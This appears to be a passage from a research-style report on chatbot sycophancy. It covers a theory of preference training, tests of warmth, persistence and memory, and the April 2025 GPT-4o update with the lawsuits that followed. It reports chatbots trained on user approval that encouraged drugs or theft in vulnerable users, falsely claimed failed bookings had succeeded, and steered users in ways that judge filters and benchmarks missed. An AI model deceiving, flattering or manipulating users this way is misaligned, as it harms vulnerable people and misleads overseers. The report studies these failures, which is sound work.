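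Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement at its base level on average. Suppose the base model agrees 20% of the time on every prompt, the gap is 0.5 on three-quarters of prompts and 2 on the rest, and β is 1. A single penalty of 1 keeps the overall rate at 20%, but agreement falls to 13% on the first group and rises to 40% on the second. If much of the second group came from users in crisis, the average would again hide the harm to them.

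Both forms of the penalty need a detector that can recognise agreement during training and a way to identify which prompts contain a mistaken belief. A judge model could look for agreement, or a small classifier could read it from the chatbot's internal activity. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) used the second method and reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. But people often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse that belief just by accepting the question's framing. Training against an imperfect detector also rewards answers that agree in ways the detector misses.

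Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty is the smallest correction that works in an idealised setting with unlimited preference data and exact optimisation. They did not train a chatbot with it, and whether it would preserve the other benefits of preference training in practice remains untested.

### When no fact is in dispute

The covariance theorem applies to any behaviour that someone can score, not just factual errors, so A could mark answers that endorse a user's account of a quarrel or their plan to cut off their family. A rater can look up whether muscle turns into fat, but it is harder to decide when such an endorsement is wrong. If a user says that a friend's silence proves a betrayal, the hurt is real but the conclusion may be unfounded. A good answer can acknowledge the hurt without accepting the conclusion.

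The effect may be stronger here than with facts, because a base model's answers probably vary more when several are defensible, which makes p(1 − p) larger. Raters also have no answer key to counter the appeal of a sympathetic reply. The preference data gives some support, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that all three datasets leaned more towards validation for contested moral and interpersonal claims than for contested factual ones. But nobody has run the full test of reward gaps and selection on emotional conversations.

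Penalising all validation would be a mistake, because acknowledging someone's feelings is often the right response. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which a simulated user exchanges five messages with a chatbot, adapting to its replies. A judge model then gives the chatbot separate scores for sycophancy and for whether it accurately acknowledged the user's feelings and choices. If a user believes the earth is flat and says friends have just humiliated them for it, the chatbot should hold to the facts while showing sympathy for the humiliation.

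With an ordinary instruction, the eight models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model but made their replies colder. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, while its failures to acknowledge the user properly rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while acknowledgment failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Either kind of failure could be bad for someone who turns to a chatbot in distress.

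A third instruction, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, avoided this trade-off. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models that Pulipaka and colleagues tried it on, without making them colder. They had tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Although it was an instruction rather than a change to the reward, the result suggests that a penalty would need a detector that can distinguish sympathy from endorsement. The researchers advise against using their judge for training because a chatbot would learn to match how the judge applies the rules.

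### Long conversations

In the theorem, a prompt includes everything the user and the chatbot have written so far, so a long conversation can change the base model's rate of agreement before reward training has any effect. If a user's persistence raises that rate from 1% to 20%, the same reward gap and pressure that would have produced 2.7% agreement at the start now produce 40%. Even if the chance of agreeing stays at 2.7% per reply, and each reply is independent, a chatbot has about a 50% chance of agreeing at least once in 25 replies. At 1% per reply, the chance would be 22%.

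An early test of longer exchanges, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), found that larger models and models trained to reason gave way less than others in the same family. Newer models still give way if the user persists. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated user who never accepts a correction and brings a new argument in every message, for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 questions was based on false assumptions, and another 100 were based on stereotypes. A model counted as giving way only if it asserted the false assumption or stereotype as a general truth.

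| Model | False claim, by turn 5 | False claim, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-claim figures include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly at the start. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because safety training explicitly penalises endorsing them, while no comparable training teaches a model to defend a fact against a persistent user. If so, a model that resists one kind of pressure may not resist another.

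A model can also agree with a user's false claim while its reasoning still contains the right answer. One simulated user insisted that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the correct explanation at first but agreed with the user on turn 12. In its written reasoning for that turn, the model called agreement a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of such cases. Being sure of the facts therefore protects a model only to the extent that it keeps giving the right answer under pressure, and these models could stop doing so while still knowing the answer.

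The model's position weakened most often when the user made emotional appeals, on 44% of those turns, compared with 20% for faulty logic and 22% for plain disagreement. This is an association, because the simulated user chose its tactics as the conversation went along. It is consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training for warmth reduced accuracy more when users expressed sadness.

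These rates are not estimates for ordinary chats, in which few people argue for 25 turns. By turn 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way on 50% of false claims when the user adapted to its replies, but on only 20% when the challenges were scripted. Pulipaka and colleagues consider the method closer to cross-examination than to normal conversation. But even in their gentler test, 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the first reply, so a single-message test would have missed them. People with fixed delusions may also be more persistent than most users, though these tests did not include them.

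It is unclear how much reward training contributes to this pattern. Tang and colleagues tested a small model, Olmo 3, before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. The version from before this training tended to repeat the same reply, which the judge counted as holding firm, so the comparison revealed little.

### Memory and user profiles

Many chatbots now keep notes about a user and add them to later conversations. The notes could make agreement more likely by showing the model what the user believes and how they see themselves. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with records from 38 students who had used a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers asked five models for advice on 10 personal conflicts adapted from an online forum, whose members had judged the person asking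 to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was in the wrong.

Sycophantic answers rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini when the models were given a memory profile distilled from the student's chats. The full chat history had much smaller effects on these three models. The difference may come partly from the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profile. Llama 4 Scout's sycophantic answers rose by 25 points with the chat history but did not change significantly with the profile. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either, so memory doesn't have to produce agreement, at least on everyday conflicts among students.

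A chatbot with memory can also claim to remember past events that the user never mentioned. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for such chatbots, includes questions about such events to check for this error. If a user is losing touch with reality, the chatbot could appear to confirm a false memory.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 14 models and invented users to separate the effect of a user profile from the effect of a longer context. A one-paragraph profile placed directly before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, and a long run of unrelated science and mathematics questions slightly reduced agreement, so length alone doesn't explain the rise. Conversations that revealed a person's character raised agreement by about 2 points,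 even when they came from someone other than the user.

The user's manner had a larger effect than the profile. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. People who are certain of a false belief are likely to sound closed to disagreement. The models also did not become more careful when the stakes were higher, since adding a profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points at both medium and high stakes.

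## Training experiments in which a few users are vulnerable

Tests on finished chatbots measure how often they give in to users, but not whether reward training causes this. To investigate the cause, Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), trained a model on the approval of simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers. This early work mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training and almost always answered appropriately before the experiment.

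### Training on simulated approval

The procedure imitated a company that keeps retraining its chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the chatbot answered users, and a second language model rated the answers from 1 to 10 as those users would. Training then made the chatbot more likely to give answers like those in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and less likely to give answers like those in the bottom sixteenth. The next round started from the updated chatbot. A simpler method, which trained the chatbot only to imitate the best conversations, gave similar results more slowly and less reliably, so the findings don't seem to depend on one algorithm.

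In four settings, the researchers used about 128,000 opening situations written by another model. At first, all users gave feedback that a chatbot could exploit.

In the therapy-talk conversations, users described a temptation such as gambling, drinking, theft or violence, and rewarded answers that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage them and sometimes advised them on how to do it. When a pharmacist considered selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets, the chatbot called the plan clever.

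In the booking help experiment, the chatbot tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong, or to raise doubts about the trip.

In the experiment on advice about actions, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking or neglecting their medication. Those who did it had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot began to leave out the negative consequences, and many more users took the harmful action. In the experiment on political questions, the chatbot already tended to agree with users, and training made it agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

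These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. They also appeared in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues tuned the training settings less carefully for Gemma, so they expect those results to understate the problem.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

Many real people who seek help with gambling or drinking would rate honest advice above encouragement, so the researchers split the users in therapy talk into two groups. Vulnerable users wanted the chatbot to endorse the harmful choice, and the others wanted advice against it. Notes written like a chatbot's memory described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

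Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage them to make harmful choices while behaving properly with everyone else. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened as the vulnerable share fell. After a training run with 10% vulnerable users, they tested the chatbot on two versions of a user who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to use it to get through his shifts. The chatbot urged him to take the drug when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but encouraged him to stay clean when they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family.

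Training favours this behaviour because it earns the highest average reward. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and an answer earns 1 if the user gets what they want and 0 if not. A chatbot that always advises caution averages 0.98, one that always encourages harm averages 0.02, and one that encourages harm only with vulnerable users averages 1.00. Shapira and colleagues' theorem leads to the same conclusion because it applies to each prompt separately. The same training can therefore raise agreement with one user and lower it with another.

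A gain of 0.02 in the average can still matter because training works on individual answers. The ratings for vulnerable users push training in one direction, and hardly any other conversations contain the same notes and could offset them. Selecting the highest ratings can also increase a small group's share of the training examples. In the published procedure, the positive examples are the top 6.25% of all conversations. If vulnerable users gave the highest ratings, they could supply nearly a third of those examples while making up 2% of the population.

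In the 2% experiment, the chatbot identified the small group of vulnerable users and gave them what they rewarded, which is different from neglecting them. Collecting more of their ratings, or giving those ratings extra weight, would therefore strengthen the harmful behaviour unless the developer also corrected the reward.

The chatbot can tailor its answers in this way only if the conversation contains clues about the person who will rate them. Paid raters usually judge conversations that reveal nothing about the rater, so a chatbot can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share. User feedback removes that protection because users rate the answers to their own prompts.

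### Which cues the chatbot used

The word "gullible" in the notes might make vulnerable users too easy to identify. In an appendix, the researchers tested other cues, this time with half of the users vulnerable. They first removed the notes and put hints about the user's type in the opening message. When the hints were fairly clear, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the notes. When they were faint, it struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.

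The researchers then restored the notes but made them differ only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to use this arbitrary cue faster than it had learned to use descriptions of gullibility, possibly because calling a user gullible made the safety-trained model more careful at first, so it took longer to discover harmful answers.

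In the hardest version, both groups of users opened with identical messages, and the chatbot could learn about a user only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20% of conversations with the others. It identified many of the vulnerable users but also harmed some users who didn't reward it.

These tests answer the objection that the result depended on one revealing word. They don't show that a model would learn to identify a 2% group from faint cues, because half of the users in the tests were vulnerable. Suppose a cue appears with 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of others, and a harmful answer gains as much reward with a vulnerable user as it loses with anyone else. If half of all users are vulnerable, 79% of those who show the cue are vulnerable, so the harmful answer gets more reward on average than a cautious one. If only 2% are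 vulnerable, the figure falls to 7%, and the cautious answer gets more. Weak cues therefore give a small group some protection, which it could lose if memory or a longer conversation made the cues stronger.

### Attempts to prevent the behaviour

As one remedy, the researchers continued safety training by mixing two publicly available safety datasets into every round, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, and neither dataset worked much better than the other.

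Another safeguard was to have a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before training and remove the harmful ones. A judge should easily see that a chatbot has encouraged theft, whatever rating the user gave. The researchers tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale, with anything scoring above 2 removed. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case, and the benefits of the helpful features didn't add up when they were combined.

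In booking help, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to steer users away from booking at all. In the researchers' example, a traveller to Bali has mentioned worries about monkeys, and the chatbot plans to suggest other dates or destinations instead of reporting that the flight search failed. A user would eventually discover that a booking didn't exist, but might never notice the steering. The judge missed much of it, even though its instructions said that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deceptive.

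Filtering failed for a different reason in therapy talk and political questions. The judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. Users kept rewarding any encouragement that got through. Filtering doesn't change the reward that favours bad examples, and small steps that each look acceptable can add up over many rounds.

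### What standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test measures whether accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user's opinion is added. The other measures whether feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions becomes kinder when users say that they like or wrote the piece. The toxicity test has the model complete each of 400 sentences 25 times and measures how often the completions are offensive.

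Scores on the three tests often hardly changed, even after training in which every user gave exploitable feedback. For therapy talk with 2% vulnerable users, the trained model scored no differently from the original. None of the tests includes a dependent user who wants permission to gamble. The extra safety training improved the scores but left the harmful behaviour in therapy talk largely intact, so a developer who relied on these tests would have thought the training had worked.

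The behaviour carried over to temptations that were not in the training prompts, and sometimes to other settings. For example, a chatbot trained to give advice on actions also lied about bookings. The tests did not cover the situations where the behaviour appeared.

A judge model reading conversations like those used in training could detect the overt harm in therapy conversations and political questions, though it often missed the subtler behaviour in the other two settings. But only the developer has those conversations. An outside tester would have to guess which users the chatbot treats differently, which would be almost impossible if the chatbot singled them out by something like a favourite colour.

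Written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the researchers asked the chatbot trained with 10% vulnerable users to give its reasons before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. They then described a user who was certain to die if he took methamphetamine, and the chatbot advised against the drug in only one of 20 responses. Some of its written reasons mentioned the user's dependence on the chatbot, which would alert a reader, but such text may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer.

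### How far the simulation can be trusted

The experiment shows what training does with exploitable feedback, but not how often real people give it, because the researchers built that feedback in. For example, they told the rating model that a vulnerable user would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and that users hate answers that refuse to engage. Finding out whether real users reward harmful answers would require ratings from real people.

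The other settings were artificial too. The booking tool consistently failed, and harmful actions led to good experiences. Language models played the users, gave the ratings and judged most of the harm. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training with up to ten was unstable and didn't produce much more harm.

Williams and colleagues reply that they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. Their main defence is the mixed-population result, which requires only a small minority of users to give bad feedback. Such feedback could come from people who want validation, who rate an answer before its consequences appear, or who can't see what the chatbot did. They add that repeatedly deploying the models to real users would be expensive and ethically difficult. As partial support, they cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which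 reinforcement learning led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

This is a good defence of the mechanism, but not of the size of the effect. The 98% of users who gave sound feedback were also discussing gambling, drinking and similar temptations, whereas most training conversations for a general chatbot would not involve these subjects. The 2% share of vulnerable users is also about 13 times OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These runs rewarded approval alone, whereas a company may combine user ratings with other signals that penalise harmful answers, as OpenAI does.

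*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could spread false information through a model's answers. Unlike the vulnerable users in the earlier experiments, these users were trying to corrupt the model, and the harm reached everyone. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) considers how to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.

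### Training for warmth

Training can also harm vulnerable users without targeting them. In the clearest test of this, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained models to be warmer, and accuracy fell most when users expressed sadness.

The study started with 1,617 shared ChatGPT conversations containing 3,667 answers. The conversations were spread evenly across factual questions, creative writing, technical work, advice, refusals and everything else, so that the models wouldn't learn to be warm only in one kind of task. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers. Its instructions, printed in an earlier version of the study (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), were to write in the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend and to validate the user's feelings, so the treatment combined a friendly tone with some validation.

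The retrained models ranged from Llama 8B to GPT-4o. Before warm training, their error rates on the four tests were between 4% and 35%. Afterwards, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average relative increase was about 60%.

When the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that they thought it was London, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion, and 6.8 points when the question contained neither a false belief nor an emotion.

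The researchers also retrained three of the models on cold answers, and these versions made significantly fewer errors than their warm counterparts in 79% of the conditions tested. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, produced a smaller and less consistent effect.

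Ibrahim and colleagues chose questions with clear answers and found early signs that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. They acknowledge that the tests may overstate the risk if real messages rarely combine personal disclosure, emotion and a factual question. Companies may also use more elaborate training that balances warmth with accuracy.

### A contrary result

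In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the damage comes from retraining on unsuitable data, not from warmth. They rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and used it to train three models of about 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on warm rewrites and another on the original answers, and both lost accuracy. The table gives averages across the three models for tests that the warmth study also used.

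| Test | Before training | After unaltered answers | After warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical exam questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Testing only the warm versions would have made warmth seem responsible for the whole loss. Shi and colleagues suggest that training on long, general conversations made the models worse at short factual questions. When they trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, most of the losses shrank or disappeared, even with warm answers.

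Their results don't fully rule out harm from warm training. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, average honesty fell from 50% to 35% after warm training on the test-like examples. It was 52% after training on the same questions with a tone matched to the subject, such as firm for sycophancy and direct for mathematics. The sycophancy test also could detect little added harm, because the original models already chose the user's view about 95% of the time.

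Both findings could be true of different models. The cold comparison in the warmth study used only larger models, which tolerated retraining well unless the answers were warm. Only the smallest model in that study lost general knowledge. Small models may get worse after almost any retraining on general conversations, while larger ones may get worse mainly because of the change in style. Nobody has tested this by training models of every size on the warm, cold and unaltered versions.

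The effect of emotion is also less consistent than the warmth study suggests. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 test questions and gave the questions to original and retrained versions of two models. Honesty under pressure improved in all six versions, and resistance to sycophancy rose slightly in most, but accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five. The original Llama model's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering the medical question.

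Neither study used reward training in its main experiments, but Shi and colleagues made one preliminary attempt at reinforcement learning, rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model mainly for empathy. The model became more empathetic, but it recalled fewer facts, was less honest under pressure, and became slightly less resistant to sycophancy. This is what one would expect if rewarding warmth makes a model worse in other ways, but the result comes from a single run on one small model.

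## The April 2025 ChatGPT update and the reported harms

Williams and colleagues simulated their users and designed the feedback to be exploitable. In April 2025, OpenAI added real users' approval to the reward for GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and released the updated model to everyone. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's account describes in unusual detail how its tuning and testing let the change through.

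### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into a single model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

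OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

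Changes that each pass testing on their own can still cause a problem when combined. Suppose an answer that corrects the user scores 1 point more than an answer that agrees, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves the correcting answer ahead by 0.6, but all three together put the agreeing answer ahead by 0.2, and training starts to favour it. It is unclear how closely this example matches the real case, because OpenAI doesn't give the weights, identify the primary signal or report what happened when it left out one change at a time.

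*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company's teams traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. This explanation fits the theory of how preference training amplifies agreement, but it is the staff's diagnosis and not the result of a published experiment.

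### Why the review let it through

The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, including most of those that tested behaviour. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff chose a handful of candidates by their scores for intelligence and safety, then gave them to some users in A/B tests. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure at the company. An OpenAI spokesperson defended it as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But return rates, like other usage figures, don't show whether people find a product useful or depend on it.

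OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they included questions about suicide and health. A model can answer a direct question about suicide well and still praise a manic user's plan to give away their savings, so these tests could easily miss the problem. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance and the way models mirror their users, but the company had not made that work part of its release process. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

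Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the new model was slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The employees who spoke to the Times describe a clearer warning. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

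Both accounts could be partly right, because a manager might record a complaint about gushing praise as a complaint about tone. If testers had identified the problem, OpenAI had the information it needed but gave it less weight than users' ratings. If they were only vaguely uneasy, a specific test might have settled the question. Either way, OpenAI released the model because the A/B results were positive, and later called that decision wrong.

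### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Complaints about the flattery started immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

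The A/B test of the update missed a fault that many ordinary users noticed within hours, so the episode is not a clear example of harm hidden in a small group. A test of ordinary size would also have included too few people in crisis to reveal harm to them. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Flattery that pleases someone in a single answer may irritate them after ten. OpenAI therefore promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who tire of flattery, but someone whose delusion the chatbot confirms may remain satisfied for weeks.

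Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the restored version, which staff called GG and which was released in late March. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding, so hundreds of millions of people returned to GG. That version had been in use for about a month without a similar rollback, which suggests that public complaints are a more reliable sign of blatant flattery than of a milder tendency to agree.

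OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, though the volunteers may include few people in crisis. The company acknowledged that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Without looking for those signs, OpenAI couldn't know how well any version served users who showed them.

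### Reported cases and lawsuits

Several news organisations have counted cases of alleged harm. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports NPR's count, and Digital Trends reports the Wall Street Journal's. The totals measure different things, and some people probably appear in more than one.

| Count | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, November 2025 | Mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT | Nearly 50, including 9 hospital admissions and 3 deaths |
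| NPR, September 2026 | Lawsuits against OpenAI and other AI companies over harms involving chatbot users | More than 30, most of them about ChatGPT |
| Wall Street Journal, October 2026 | Violence and suicides linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 | At least 7 suicides, 1 murder-suicide and 1 mass shooting |
| Wall Street Journal, October 2026 | Lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harm from GPT-4o | At least 13 |

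In many of the cases the Times found, the chatbot supported an extraordinary belief. It told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension and an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his own life. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions.

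OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. In court it argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of ChatGPT, and noted that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted selectively from chats that needed more context. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. That number doesn't resolve the dispute, because a chatbot can respond properly many times and still do serious harm with a few replies.

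In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the lawyers alleged OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. The allegation concerns the original 2024 release, not the April 2025 update. A California court later combined some of the mental health cases into one proceeding. OpenAI then asked people to reserve judgment, since first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

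Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI on 1 July 2026. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death* (So, 2026) describes the suit as reportedly the first to focus on disabled users. Lines alleges that his conversations with GPT-4o in 2025 turned a manic episode into a delusion that lasted for weeks. He says the chatbot endorsed his belief that he was Jesus Christ, later posed as a divine being itself, and encouraged him when he wrote that he wanted to die. He attempted suicide and survived. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards support, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions, led to self-harm*.

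Lines also says that he repeatedly told the chatbot he was taking medication for the disorder. If so, his case differs from the earlier example of a sleepless user whose excitement might or might not be mania, because the relevant information was in the text and the chatbot failed to act on it.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its complaint cites the company's admission that GPT-4o's answers had become overly supportive, PPC Land reports. The same month, a coalition of 42 states demanded records from OpenAI on subjects including sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Those records could reveal much more about OpenAI's internal decisions than the company has published.

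On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has age-specific protections many other AI products lack (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

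OpenAI also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). This average counters a claim that typical teenagers overuse ChatGPT, but it is weak evidence about those at greatest risk. If 99 teenagers each used it for 10 minutes a day and one used it for eight hours, the average would be under 15 minutes.

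More suits followed that autumn. Two days after the states sued, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, allege that she died in February 2026 after ChatGPT advised her to reduce her medication and reassured her as her seizures became more frequent. The tabloid RadarOnline's *Full Story of How ChatGPT Is Facing Lawsuits Over Its Alleged Role* (2026) reports that she exchanged 10,761 messages with ChatGPT in September 2025 alone, about 360 a day. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and said ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

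In November James Gates of North Carolina sued, alleging that GPT-4o had reinforced his estranged wife's unfounded fears about him and helped her plan to kill him. Prosecutors had dropped criminal charges against her for lack of evidence. OpenAI said it had banned her account and given information to the police, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'*. Gates said that she didn't fit the usual picture of a vulnerable user. State attorneys general had written in a letter on the Iowa Attorney General's website that sycophantic answers have also harmed people with no prior vulnerability. If so, a developer can't find everyone at risk by looking for users with a diagnosis, because the dangerous state may develop during the conversations.

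### What the cases can establish

These cases are the best available evidence of how severe the outcomes can be. In the available transcripts, the chatbot fails by accepting a belief or a grievance, building on it, and sometimes discouraging the user from turning to other people. Much of this happens over long periods, and OpenAI acknowledged after the Raine suit that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. Testers can use these details to design simulated users, even if a court later finds that OpenAI was not liable.

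The reported cases can't establish how often such harm occurs. Journalists and lawyers learn of a case when a survivor comes forward or a relative reads the chats, so they miss many others, and people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue. Dividing the Times's 50 cases by 800 million weekly users would give a tiny fraction, but that fraction would not be the risk to a user with psychosis.

Causation is also hard to establish from individual cases. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, a population of 800 million would have about 72,000 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some of the people who died would have used it shortly beforehand. A transcript can show that the chatbot wrote something dangerous, but not what the person would have done without it. People in growing distress may also use a chatbot more, so long conversations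 could be partly a symptom of the crisis. Comparing similar users who happened to receive different versions would give much stronger evidence.

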